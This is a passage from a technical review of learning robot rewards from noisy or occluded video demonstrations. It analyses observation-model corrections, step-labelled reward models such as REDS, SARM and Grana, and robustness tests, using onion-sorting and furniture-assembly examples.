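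Overestimating the rate does less harm here. At an assumed 35%, the formula gives negative shares, and the closest possible fit is again a perfect sorter. However, a worker who carelessly returned a fifth of the blemished onions would also look perfect, because the learner would attribute the worker's mistakes to the camera. Parac and Ardon found the opposite when tracking task steps, where doubling the assumed error rate did more harm than halving it.

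The learner cannot tell from the record alone which row of the table is right. A perfect sorter filmed with a 30% error rate produces the same four percentages as a worker who returns most blemished onions and is filmed with a 20% error rate. The learner therefore needs other information. If it knows that 10% of the onions are blemished, it can infer that the error rate is 30%, because only that rate would give 34% of them the label "bad". Labeling the same onion more than once also helps if the errors are independent, because two labels would disagree 42% of the time at a 30% error rate but 32% of the time at 20%.

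The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.3 this multiplies the error by 2.5, so the learner needs about six times as much footage for the same precision. It needs 100 times as much at e = 0.45 and 2,500 times as much at e = 0.49. At e = 0.5 the labels carry no information.

If each onion takes about five state–action pairs, the 12 recordings of Suresh and Doshi would contain about 320 onions. With one label per onion and 10% of the onions blemished, the corrected estimate would reverse the preference by chance roughly one time in 20, even if the correction used the true error rate of 30%. Someone would also have to check about 320 labels by hand to be fairly sure that the error rate is above 25%, and with that much checking they could correct the labels in all 12 recordings. An observation model saves work only if the same camera then films much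 more footage under the same conditions.

### Hidden positions, then hidden actions

In *Activity Forecasting*, Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012) forecast people's movements and destinations from noisy visual data. They use a hidden-variable Markov decision process and assume that a person knows their own location, while the learner has only a tracker's estimate of it.

Osa and colleagues explain that the method extends maximum-entropy IRL by adding the logarithm of the observation probability to the features of each state. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its weighted features, so a weight of 1 on the new feature multiplies the trajectory's probability by the probability of the tracker's output. A smaller weight means less trust in the tracker. The model assumes that the tracker's errors are Gaussian. If their standard deviation is half a metre, a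 position 1 metre from the tracker's estimate has 14% of the observation probability of a position that matches it.

Treating the observation as another feature lets the learner keep using the methods of maximum-entropy IRL, which limits the extra work. But the observation depends only on the person's position, so the model cannot represent an action recogniser that confuses two actions.

Osa and colleagues also describe a 2012 method by Boularias and others that smooths out noise using correlations between the actions in similar states. It requires heavy computation. In onion sorting, the smoothing could also introduce errors, because two states that differ only in the onion's condition look very similar but call for opposite actions.

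Shahryari and Doshi included actions in the observation model in 2017. Their learner was a robot that had to slip past a patrolling robot, using a microphone and a range finder instead of video. It used expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden data and fitting the reward:

1. Start with random reward weights and work out the policy they imply.
2. Use that policy, the transition probabilities and the observation model to weight the possible trajectories. Calculate how often each reward feature would occur on average.
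3. Use maximum-entropy IRL to find reward weights that reproduce those averages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the averages settle.

The second step takes the most computation. To avoid summing over all trajectories, the program uses Gibbs sampling. It starts with one trajectory, picks a random point in it, redraws the state or action there to fit its neighbours and the sensor readings, and repeats this many times. Suresh and Doshi describe expectation maximisation as slow and prone to settling on a reward that is only the best among similar ones.

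Hidden actions caused another difficulty. A robot's loudness indicates its distance, but only a change in loudness shows whether it is approaching or leaving. An observation would then depend on the previous reading, which the likelihood does not allow. Shahryari and Doshi solved this by fitting a curve to all the readings within one decision period and treating the curve as a single observation.

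A simpler method used the same observation model but kept only the most likely state and action at each moment, so comparing it with the full method isolates the value of keeping the alternatives. With real robots and a limit of 30 minutes per run, the full method succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, the simpler one in 4, and attacking at a random time in 1. If the full and simpler methods were equally good, each succeeding about 55% of the time, they would still differ by at least three successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons, so these runs alone are weak evidence that the full method is better. In simulation, the full method also had a lower inverse learning error (ILE) than the simpler one as noise increased.

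### Readings that come from something else

A detector may also respond to an object unrelated to the demonstration, such as a passer-by's blue shirt when the target is a blue gripper. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) gives each detection a hidden label for its source, which could be the demonstrator or one of several distractions.

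The procedure begins with recordings free of distractions, in which the program counts how often each kind of detection occurs in each state and action. These counts form a prior for the observation model. An engineer then lists every possible distraction and sets rules for how likely each detection is to come from each source. One rule, for instance, set an 80% chance that an onion-coloured patch close to the gripper was the onion the demonstrator was handling.

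The program repeatedly resamples the sources, states and actions, then updates the observation model from the results. Once the model stops changing, expectation maximisation uses the estimated trajectories to improve the reward, and the sampling starts again. The amount of computation grows with the number of detections, because each one has its own hidden source.

Updating the observation model also lets the learner use clues it wasn't programmed to use. Bogert and Doshi placed a mirror behind the demonstrator, a simulated robot arm sorting onions. When something blocked the direct view, the learner could still use the reflections, because it had learned from the updates which reflections go with which states.

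In a 5 × 5 grid test, the learner received 40 detections per step, divided equally among the demonstrator and the distractions. With fairly accurate information about the detections' sources, it did nearly as well as a learner given the true trajectories, even with 13 distractions, when only about 7% of the detections came from the demonstrator. A learner that attributed every detection to the demonstrator got worse quickly as distractions increased.

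The simulated onion task had three distractions. With perfect trajectories, IRL needed two demonstrations to reach zero error, one for each kind of onion. The full method came close to zero error with four or more. Extra demonstrations did not reduce error when the method treated all sources as equally likely, or when the most likely state and action were simply picked at each step. The result therefore depended heavily on the engineer's rules about sources. The method also requires a complete, fixed list of distractions, which is easier to provide in a laboratory than in a busy warehouse.

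### MMAP-BIRL

Suresh and Doshi released marginal maximum a posteriori Bayesian IRL (MMAP-BIRL) in 2021. It combines the observation model with occlusion, and searches for the single most probable set of reward weights after summing over everything hidden. It assumes that the learner knows the error rates, which parts of the recording are missing, and the expert's MDP apart from the reward. It also assumes that each output depends only on the state and action at that moment.

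The program draws initial reward weights from a Gaussian prior. To fill a gap in the recording, it searches forwards from the last observation before the gap and backwards from the first one after it, and keeps only the observations that both searches can reach. If the onion is in the worker's hand before the gap and in the bin after it, this rules out any sequence that never reaches the bin. The program then repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction that most increases their probability, until they settle.

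In the worst case, the running time of the gap search grows exponentially with half the length of the gap. Otherwise, the program spends most of its time solving the MDP and finding which rewards would leave the current policy optimal, which takes on the order of |S|³|A| operations, or about 550,000 for the onion task. If the new weights give a reward within that set, the program can reuse an earlier gradient.

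The first test was a simulated 4 × 4 grid in which a drone watched a fugitive who was avoiding two squares and heading for a third. In the basic version, when the fugitive reached the goal, the drone's sensors had a 30% chance of reporting the neighbouring square instead. This error is systematic, but a learner that knows about it can correct it.

Suresh and Doshi varied the noise from 20% to 45% without occlusion, and the occlusion from 10% to 40% with either no noise or 30% noise. They compared three methods:

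- MMAP-BIRL.
- HiddenDataEM, an expectation-maximisation method for occlusion, to which they added the same observation model.
- MAP-BIRL, the older method that MMAP-BIRL extends, which takes noisy labels at face value and ignores gaps.

MMAP-BIRL had the lowest ILE, and MAP-BIRL's error rose the most as conditions got worse. The runs without occlusion come closest to isolating the benefit of the observation model, because MAP-BIRL and MMAP-BIRL differ there mainly in how they treat noise.

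In one comparison with 30% noise and four gaps per trajectory, MMAP-BIRL inferred weights of −0.72 and −0.84 for the squares to avoid and 0.69 for the goal. The true weights were −0.5, −1 and 0.1. The inferred weights had the right signs and order, but the goal weight was about seven times its true value.

The second test used the 12 onion-sorting recordings, which have about 30% noise. Suresh and Doshi deleted more states at random to create higher levels of occlusion. MMAP-BIRL again had the lowest ILE and ran more than ten times faster than HiddenDataEM, although it had been slightly slower on the small grid.

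A robot arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with each of two learned policies. Precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that ended up in the bin.

| | MMAP-BIRL | HiddenDataEM |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.615 |
| Recall | 0.767 | 0.64 |
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 of 30 | 16 of 25 |
| Good onions put in the bin | 2 of 20 | 10 of 25 |
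| All onions sorted correctly | 41 of 50 | 31 of 50 |

The gap in onions sorted correctly is larger than chance would usually produce over 50 trials (z ≈ 2.2). But both methods had an observation model, and MAP-BIRL was not tested, so the physical test compares two ways of using an observation model and does not show the value of having one. The policies also sorted batches with different shares of blemished onions, which affects precision. Some of the 28 mistakes may have come from the robot's own vision during the test.

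At least half of the onions in these batches were blemished. If the demonstrations had a similar mix, a 30% label error would have weakened the inferred preference without reversing it. A belt with few blemished onions would have been a harder and more informative test.

### Learning the error rates

All these methods need someone to measure the vision system's errors or at least provide a good prior. Arora and colleagues tried to remove this requirement with RIMEO, a method published in 2022 that learns the observation model and then the reward.

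Their version of the onion task has 22 states and 5 actions, or 110 state–action pairs. A full observation model would need a probability for each pairing of a true state–action pair with a reported one, 12,100 in total. RIMEO instead describes each pair with eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the onion is blemished, and learns how reliably the vision system perceives each feature. The probability of an output is then

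O ≈ (product of P_j over the features that match the truth) × (product of 1 − P_j over those that do not),

where P_j is the probability of perceiving feature j correctly. With only two features, correct 70% and 90% of the time, the chance of getting just the first one wrong would be 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%.

RIMEO processes the footage in sessions. In each session it:

1. averages the confidence scores that the vision system gave to each kind of output
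2. finds values of P_j that reproduce those averages, choosing the least committed set (the one with maximum entropy) if several fit
3. samples possible true trajectories with the resulting observation model
4. updates the reward with the method of Shahryari and Doshi, and carries a short summary forward to the next session.

Arora and colleagues compared it with RIFOM, a simpler version that assumes every observation is correct and counts how often each feature appears. They also tested adversarial IRL and maximum-likelihood IRL, neither of which learns an observation model.

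On videos of a person sorting onions, RIMEO's policy eventually chose the same action as the person in 96% of states. RIFOM and maximum-likelihood IRL both reached about 70%, and adversarial IRL never exceeded 48%. RIMEO took 97 seconds on average, compared with 86 seconds for RIFOM and about 8 minutes for adversarial IRL. A simulated robot arm then sorted 24 onions with each policy.

| Policy | Blemished onions binned (of 12) | Good onions binned (of 12) | Precision | Recall |
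|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7 | 0 | 100% | 58% |
| RIMEO | 8 | 1 | 89% | 67% |
| RIFOM | 8 | 3 | 73% | 67% |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 7 | 3 | 70% | 58% |
| Adversarial IRL | 5 | 4 | 56% | 42% |

RIMEO outperformed RIFOM in sorting by only two onions. Its 96% agreement with the person's actions, compared with 70% for RIFOM, is stronger evidence of its advantage.

The other task was a simulated patrol with 124 states and four observation features. Arora and colleagues made the learner misperceive "move forward" and "turn right" 30% of the time. RIMEO's observation model was again closer to the true one than RIFOM's, and its policy matched the patroller's actions more often than the other three methods' policies did.

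The method's weak point is its use of confidence scores. A score of 0.8 indicates the error rate reliably only if the detector is right in 80% of such cases. If the onion detector is 80% confident on average but right only 70% of the time, a learner that relied on the scores would assume an error rate of 20% when the actual rate is 30%. On a belt with 10% blemished onions, that underestimate is enough to leave the preference reversed. A shadow that hides a blemish could easily cause such overconfidence, because the onion looks unblemished in the image.

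RIMEO also has a proven bound on how much worse its learned reward explains the data than the true reward does. The proof assumes that the estimated observation model approaches the true one as observations accumulate, so it does not cover a detector that stays overconfident. The bound is also loose, because it multiplies the error in the observation model by the number of features and the length of the longest trajectory. For eight features and 135 steps, that would be a factor of 1,080.

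These robot tests all predate 2023 and used the detectors of the time. Later work has applied similar ideas elsewhere. Shrestha's 2025 thesis combined learned hidden states with adversarial IRL, and in 2026 Parac and Ardon used known detector error rates to track task steps.

### When the observation model is wrong

An observation model needs to capture the direction of the detector's errors as well as their overall rate. Suppose 10% of onions are blemished and the detector's 30% error rate consists entirely of false alarms, so it flags a third of the good onions and never misses a blemish. A learner that assumes a 30% error rate on both good and blemished onions would conclude that the worker bins 57% of blemished onions, when the true figure is 100%. It would correctly infer that the worker prefers to bin blemished onions, but would greatly underestimate the strength of that preference.

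RIMEO's product formula also assumes that the vision system gets each feature right or wrong independently. Arora and colleagues checked that the features had little correlation, 0.03 on average across pairs, but errors in uncorrelated features can still be correlated. When Soans and colleagues removed the detector that cropped the image to the robot, both the action and the orientation labels became much less accurate. If a similar failure occurred in a few frames, several features would be wrong at once more often than the formula predicts.

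Errors that persist over time can make the correction harmful. Suppose a shadow hides the blemish on an onion, and the detector labels the onion "good" in ten consecutive frames. A learner that assumes independent 30% errors treats the frames as ten separate pieces of evidence. Starting from a 10% chance that the onion is blemished, it ends up with odds of 43,000 to 1 that the onion is good. If the ten frames amount to a single observation, the odds should be only 21 to 1. When the worker then bins the onion, the overconfident learner will almost certainly conclude that the worker binned a good one.

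The vision system itself creates some dependence between outputs. Asali and colleagues' network reads each frame together with the four before it, so two consecutive outputs share four of their five images. Bogert and Doshi note that a camera can generate hundreds or thousands of detections per second, many of them duplicates, but their model counts each one as a separate draw.

To reduce the effect of these correlated errors, the learner could use fewer frames, spaced far enough apart for the errors to be roughly independent. It could also treat a stretch of footage as a single observation, as Shahryari and Doshi did with sound. A third option is to add a hidden variable for whether the onion is in shadow, so that a single cause explains the whole run of errors. This would double the number of states from 48 to 96 and multiply the computation in the |S|³ part of MMAP-BIRL by eight. Someone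 would also have to know that shadows are a problem.

### When the recording lacks the vital information

No correction can help if blemished and unblemished onions produce the same outputs equally often. This happens at e = 0.5, where the formula divides by zero. At best, the learner can detect that something is missing.

The 2026 method of Benac and colleagues, which looks for the smallest adjustments that make an expert's actions seem nearly optimal, offers a way to measure the problem. For each episode, it adjusts the reward that all the episodes share:

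adjusted reward(x, a) = shared reward(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) z_k,a.

Here x is the recorded state, and each μ_k is a location among the recorded states. The function κ is close to 1 near μ_k and falls towards 0 further away, so each adjustment z_k,a changes the reward for action a only near μ_k. A penalty keeps the adjustments few and small, and the sum of their absolute values measures how much information may be missing.

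Benac and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment and real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care. The table shows how often the shared reward and the adjusted reward predicted the expert's action. The navigation results cover only the places where the hidden information mattered.

| Task | What the record contains | Shared reward | Adjusted reward | Size of adjustments |
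|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Position; one hidden fact controls one turn | 68% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Position; one hidden fact controls two turns | 60% | 98% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Position; two hidden facts control one turn each | 59% | 97% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All variables except a weak predictor | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two tissue measurements | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
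| Cancer | Time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, where the researchers knew what information was hidden, the adjustments were larger when more was hidden. In intensive care, adding weak predictors to the record barely changed the size of the adjustments, while adding all the recorded variables more than halved it. The researchers did not know what the intensive-care records left out, so the remaining 5.63 could reflect either missing information or inconsistent decisions by doctors.

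The adjustments also show where a record is inadequate. In the cancer test that recorded only time, the shared reward predicted treatment badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method made large adjustments near those months.

Benac and colleagues did not test the method on video. Applying it there would require splitting a recording of many onions into short episodes, one per onion, because each adjustment stays fixed for a whole episode. The method may also struggle with high-dimensional states, where it would need much more data to place the adjustments well.

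It cannot distinguish missing information from wrong labels, but it could still help people find the errors. In the example with 10% blemished onions and 30% flipped labels, the shared reward would favour returning every onion to the belt. The episodes that needed large adjustments would be the 10% in which the worker used the bin. A person watching those clips would see a blemished onion in every one, including the 30% of them that the detector had labelled good.

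## What else makes reward learning from video more robust?

An observation model corrects for perception errors only if someone knows or can estimate how often they occur. Other methods try to improve the learner's inputs, make the reward depend on the current step of the task, use failed attempts to correct the reward, or train the reward to stay the same despite changes in appearance.

### More cameras

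If a passer-by blocks the front camera, a side camera can usually still see the worker. MVSA-Net, Asali and colleagues' multi-camera network, recognised states and actions under occlusion more accurately than a single-camera version. REDS, the reward model from *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, combined a front camera with wrist cameras in its furniture-assembly tests so that hidden objects would not produce misleading rewards.

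The benefit depends on how the program combines the views. The table adds a third rule to the earlier example. In that example, 10% of onions are blemished, and each camera independently misses 30% of blemishes and wrongly flags 5% of good onions.

| When the program marks an onion as blemished | Blemishes missed | False alarms | Share of marked onions that really are blemished |
|---|---|---|---|
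| One camera finds a blemish (only one in use) | 30% | 5% | 61% |
| Any of three cameras finds a blemish | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| At least two of three cameras find a blemish | 22% | 0.7% | 92% |

The onion pipeline counts an onion as blemished if any one camera detects a blemish. Requiring two cameras to agree gives the learner a much cleaner record and avoids the reversed preference. But it would miss any blemish that only one camera can see, so a robot sorting onions might still do better with the one-camera rule. The program can require agreement when learning from video and use the one-camera rule when sorting.

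Extra cameras do not correct an error that they all share. Suppose each camera still misses 30% of blemishes, but 20% of blemishes are under the worker's fingers and no camera can see them. Each camera then misses 12.5% of the rest. Three cameras together miss

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%,

compared with 3% if all the misses were independent. A hundred cameras would still miss 20%. The same applies to three cameras whose detectors learned from the same badly labelled photographs.

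### Objects instead of images

GraphIRL, which Kumar, Zamora and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces each image with a graph of the detected objects and their relative positions. It aligns videos of the same task in time and rewards the robot more as its graph gets closer to the one at the end of a demonstration. The graph leaves out wallpaper and the appearance of the demonstrator's arm, so these can affect the reward only by confusing the object detector.

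However, the detector's errors carry over to the graph. If the detector misses an onion, the graph will not include it. A graph of positions also cannot represent a blemish, so in onion sorting it would show where each onion went but not the reason it was put there.

### REDS: step labels as the true reward

In the demonstrations that REDS learns from, every frame has the number of the step under way. REDS treats these numbers as the true reward and minimises the EPIC distance between them and its own output. On its own, this could produce a staircase that gives the robot no guidance within a step. REDS therefore adds a penalty for pairs of frames from the same demonstration:

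max(0, ε − (R(later frame) − R(earlier frame))).

The penalty disappears when the later frame scores at least ε higher than the earlier one.

Nobody labels the robot's steps while it practises, so REDS compares the last few frames with a written description of each step, such as "a robot arm picking up the white leg", and chooses the closest match. It adds a small bonus to earlier steps, so an ambiguous frame usually counts as the earlier step. This reduces false reports of progress, but it also means that some real progress is recognised late.

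In the hardest test, a real robot arm had to attach a leg to a tabletop, a task from the furniture-assembly benchmark FurnitureBench. Each reward model learned from 300 demonstrations, and the robot then practised for 150 episodes. The table shows the average number of steps completed over 20 attempts.

| Reward model | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| DrS | 1.05 | 1.10 |
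| REDS | 1.10 | 2.45 |

VIPER rewards the robot when a video-prediction model assigns its video a high probability. DrS learns a separate reward for each step, and here a person identified the current step. DrS still barely improved, so knowing the step is not enough if the reward gives little guidance within it. REDS did much better, but on average the robot still did not get as far as inserting the leg, the fourth of six listed steps. The published table does not report the spread across training runs.

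These results do not show that REDS tolerates wrong step labels. Scripts with access to the simulator's state labelled the simulated tasks, and people labelled the furniture videos. None of the experiments deliberately corrupted the demonstration labels.

REDS would probably copy such errors, because it matches its labels closely. On new FurnitureBench videos, its EPIC distance from the human labels was only 0.07, equivalent to a correlation of 0.99. Suppose a worker inspects an onion for 90 frames and places it over the next 10, but the annotator marks the end of inspection 5 frames late. The labels are correct for 95% of the frames, but their EPIC distance from the correct labels is 0.39.

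REDS also had trouble detecting small changes, such as a leg turning as the robot screws it in. *SARM* adds that choosing steps by their descriptions becomes unreliable when the descriptions are similar. "Placing a good onion" and "placing a blemished onion" would be such a pair.

### SARM: a fixed amount of progress for each step

SARM also uses step labels, but it trains one network to identify the step and another to estimate progress within it. It calculates the average share of a demonstration that each step takes, and labels each frame with

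progress = total share of earlier steps + share of this step × fraction of this step completed.

If inspection takes 90% of the average demonstration and placement the other 10%, an onion that the worker has just finished inspecting gets a label of 0.90, whether the inspection took 30 frames or 300. A boundary error now has a limited effect. Marking the end of a 90-frame inspection 5 frames late lowers the label at the true end from 0.90 to about 0.85.

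The training data were unusually clean. Annotators discarded demonstrations that lacked the full sequence of steps or contained serious mistakes, such as an arm hitting the table hard. The researchers also added clips in which part of the video runs backwards, to show the model what losing progress looks like.

They then tested the model on 36 real attempts by a robot to fold a T-shirt, which included many mistakes. The table shows how many attempts of each type the reward models classified correctly. ReWiND also learns from reversed clips but does not use step labels.

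| Reward model | Successes (of 12) | Partial successes (of 12) | Failures (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDS | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| ReWiND | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| SARM without reversed clips | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| SARM, with the test videos' brightness altered | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| SARM | 12 | 11 | 12 |

(The overall score published for REDS corresponds to 21 correct attempts, not the 27 in this breakdown.) Without the reversed clips, SARM scored failed attempts too highly but was slightly more accurate on demonstrations, so a test on successful demonstrations alone would have missed the problem.

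In SARM's main robot experiment, the robot's policy learned to copy human actions, with more weight given to those followed by a rise in the reward model's estimate of progress. This limits the damage from a wrong reward, because the policy does not search for new behaviour that the reward model overrates. The next table gives success rates after the full training period.

| How the policy used the demonstrations | Folding a flat shirt | Folding a crumpled shirt |
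|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only those under two minutes, equal weights | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The last two rows use the same demonstrations and weighting method, so they compare the two reward models fairly directly. But with only 12 trials each, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3 versus 8 about one time in ten.

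### SARM2: the same step names for every task

SARM needs new step labels and a new step classifier for each task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the task-specific steps with 21 general actions, such as "pick", "insert" and "fold", and a fallback class for everything else. The recognised action determines which parts of a second network estimate progress.

Over ten tasks, SARM2's mean squared error on new demonstrations was 0.020, about 44% lower than the 0.036 of ReWiND, the best of the other models. The paper's abstract claims an 80% reduction over the strongest baselines, but its table shows a reduction that large only against a much weaker model. Removing the step recogniser raised SARM2's error to 0.034, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from recognising the action.

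A shared vocabulary can also omit important distinctions. Putting an onion in the bin and returning it to the belt would both count as "place", and the list has no word for inspecting. The progress network also receives the images and the task name, so it might learn the difference from those, but the action label would not help.

SARM2 also drops SARM's fixed amount of progress per step and instead predicts the share of the video that remains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found this easier to fine-tune on attempts of different lengths, but it means the same half-folded shirt can again get different labels in a fast demonstration and a slow one.

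### What annotators should mark

In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to mark step boundaries and any stretch in which the robot performed badly or lost progress, because step boundaries alone cannot show that a robot dropped a screw and picked it up again. A program turns these marks into a progress curve. If six of nine steps are complete and the robot drops the screw during the seventh, progress falls to 6/9 and rises again as the robot recovers.

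The researchers compared four kinds of annotation, using 12 annotators and 100 recordings. Two reviewers checked each annotation. The acceptance rate is the share of annotations that followed the instructions without needing revision.

| What annotators provided | Accepted | Minutes of work per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| A progress score for chosen moments | 76% | 2.6 |
| Quality of the action only | 90% | 1.4 |
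| Step boundaries only | 96% | 1.1 |
| Step boundaries and quality | 90% | 1.5 |

Marking only step boundaries was the quickest and most consistent method, but it misses setbacks within a step. When only quality is marked, a dropped screw erases the credit for the six finished steps. Marking both took slightly longer and captured both setbacks and finished steps. The acceptance rate measures whether annotators followed the rules, not whether the resulting curve was right.

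Cao and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by using them to train Robometer, an existing reward model. They measured how often the model scored a well-executed moment above a badly executed moment of the same step, and how often its score fell after a failure and rose during the recovery.

| Robometer's training | Airplane: quality ranked correctly | Airplane: failure and recovery tracked | Car: quality ranked correctly | Car: failure and recovery tracked |
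|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released version | 69.0% | 57.9% | 44.5% | 68.5% |
| Trained with its original labels | 63.9% | 59.7% | 76.0% | 49.3% |
| Trained with the new labels | 83.8% | 70.2% | 87.0% | 84.9% |

Both measures are necessary because a model whose scores vary randomly can appear to track many failures and recoveries, but it ranks quality correctly only half the time. On the car task, the released version tracked 68.5% of failures and recoveries but ranked quality worse than chance.

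### When the reward model picks the wrong step

Grana, the reward model that Cao and colleagues built with these labels, chooses the current step from a written list and estimates progress within it. If it has chosen step number k + 1 out of K, its estimate for the whole task is

(k + progress within the step) / K.

A wrong choice of step therefore changes the reward directly. To limit this effect, the researchers also train the model on its own wrong choices. If it picks a later step than the true one, the correct progress within that step is 0, and if it picks an earlier one, it is 1.

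Suppose six steps are complete and the seventh is half done, so true progress is 6.5 steps. If the model mistakenly picks the eighth step and gives it half credit, it reports 7.5. If it has learned to give that step no credit, it reports 7, which halves the error.

An experiment on assembling a toy car shows how much the choice of step matters. Grana had no training on this task. In the second and third rows, GPT-6, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, chose the steps.

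| Who chose the step | Who estimated progress within it | Correct steps | Typical error, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grana | Grana | 69% | 1.38 |
| GPT-6 | Grana | 87% | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 | GPT-6 | 87% | 0.52 |
| Grana, after 15 labelled videos of the task | Grana, after the same training | 95% | 0.39 |

The first two rows use the same model to estimate progress within a step, so almost all of the 64% drop in error comes from choosing the right step or one closer to it. GPT-6's wrong choices must also have been closer to the correct step than Grana's. If wrong choices caused the whole error, Grana's were typically about 2.5 steps off and GPT-6's about 1.3. Accuracy counts all wrong choices equally, so it understates the improvement.

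With 15 labelled videos per task, Grana had the lowest error of any model tested on each of the five long tasks, 16% to 32% below the next best. These errors measure distance from curves that Cao and colleagues drew using their own rules, which assume, for example, that a finished step stays finished. If the airplane's wing fell off while the robot was inserting the screw, the wing would still count as attached.

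The evidence from policies is weaker. In four comparisons on the airplane and car tasks, robots that gave more weight to actions with a larger gain in estimated progress succeeded in two or three more of 12 trials than robots that copied all actions equally.

### Learning from the robot's own failures

To cover behaviour that good demonstrations never show, REDS trains a robot on the first version of the reward, collects its poor attempts and retrains the reward on them. Labelling these attempts by hand would take too long, so REDS labels them automatically. When an attempt no longer looks enough like the step it should be performing, REDS marks that step as failed and assigns all the remaining frames to it.

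| Test videos | Correct steps before retraining | Correct steps after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Poor attempts | 70.9% | 91.5% |

Retraining fixed most of the mistakes on poor attempts and lowered the score on expert ones by only 2 points. Policies trained on the new reward also did better. However, the reward model is trained partly on its own labels, so if it confidently labels a failure as a success, retraining can reinforce that mistake. Loosening the threshold for accepting a step did lead to more mislabeled frames and worse policies. In the furniture task, the researchers also corrected some of the automatic labels by hand.

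For this stage, SARM2 instead has people label up to about 100 attempts by the first, weakest policy. The reward model then scores all later attempts without further labels. After three rounds of practice, the robot folded flat shorts in 12 of 12 trials, folded crumpled ones in 8 of 12 and cleaned a whiteboard in 18 of 20. With a version of Robometer trained on the same labelled attempts, it succeeded in 10, 5 and 13 trials, respectively. With only a record of success or failure at the end of each attempt, it succeeded in 7, 2 and 11. Later policies may make new mistakes that the one-time labelling does not cover.

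Chen and colleagues check RoboLongR, the reward model that penalises steps in the wrong order, for errors throughout training. They flag any failed attempt whose score rose above 0.65. After three flagged attempts in a row on the same task, the program adjusts the reward model to lower its scores for all three. Average success over 18 simulated tasks was 31.8% with this correction and 28.4% without it.

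The correction requires three high-scoring failures in a row, so it reacts slowly to an occasional exploit. If 14% of attempts are high-scoring failures and each attempt is independent, it takes about 420 attempts on average to get three in a row, compared with 14 attempts at a rate of 50%. The real-robot tests allowed 120 attempts per task, so an exploit would usually have to become common before the program corrected it.

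The correction also requires a reliable signal of whether the task succeeded. That signal shows that an attempt failed but not where it went wrong, so the program lowers the score of every frame in the attempt. A robot that opened a drawer properly and then dropped the toy loses credit for opening the drawer too, a side effect that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

They also cite RARM, a 2026 reward model that uses confidence gating to handle unreliable estimates. Gating generally reduces or withholds a reward when the model has low confidence in it. This could stop a blurred frame from producing a large reward, but it would not stop a mistake made with high confidence, such as classifying a shadowed blemish as healthy skin. It may also withhold guidance when a hand covers the object, which is often when the robot is picking it up or putting it down.

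### Ignoring changes in appearance

A reward should not change because someone turned on a lamp. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, introduced DiTaR, which tries to separate what matters to the task from the rest of the image. It does so in two stages:

1. A network learns to reconstruct the later part of a short clip from the earlier part, a written instruction and a small code. The instruction already describes the task, so the code has a reason to store other details, such as the background.
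2. The researchers freeze that network and take the instruction away from its decoder. A second code, computed from the video, must now supply the missing information about the task. DiTaR uses only this second code to describe the clip when it calculates the reward.

A further model learns how the second code normally changes during a task. If e_t is the mismatch between its prediction and what happened at time t, the reward is

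r_t = exp(−e_t) − exp(−e_{t−Δ}),

where Δ is a short interval. The robot gains when its behaviour starts to fit the expected pattern better and loses when the fit gets worse. Before rescaling, most of these gains and losses cancel over an attempt, so the robot earns little by moving back and forth between a good and a bad position.

In all the simulated policy tests, the robot also received the benchmark's own reward for completing the task and a bonus for exploring. The table shows average final success rates.

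| Learned reward added | 12 MetaWorld tasks | 4 ManiSkill tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

In five of the six comparisons for the older models, the robot performed worse with a learned reward than without one. DiTaR improved both averages, but ignoring appearance may not be the only reason. It learned mostly from large collections of robot videos, whereas the three older models learned from expert videos of the test tasks. The benchmark's own reward also correctly signaled success, which could limit the damage from errors in any of the learned rewards.

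Li and colleagues also report that DiTaR's reward is stable under irrelevant visual changes. Similarly, REDS trained robots successfully in simulated scenes with new lighting and table positions, but its authors warn that larger changes in background or camera angle could cause problems.

A reward can be stable and still be wrong. A model that gives every frame a reward of 0.5 is perfectly stable under any change of lighting or camera, but the robot can learn nothing from it. A model that misidentifies the upper drawer as the middle one may keep making the same error after the camera zooms in.

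A useful test therefore also changes something that should affect the reward. Besides the demonstrations with steps in the wrong order, Chen and colleagues made copies in which they replaced a segment with the same step from another successful video. The table shows how far the average reward fell after each kind of edit.

| Edit | Desired change | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step from another video | None | 0.03 | 0.05 |
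| Steps in the wrong order | A large fall | 0.04 | 0.40 |

By the first test alone, ReWiND would look slightly better than RoboLongR.

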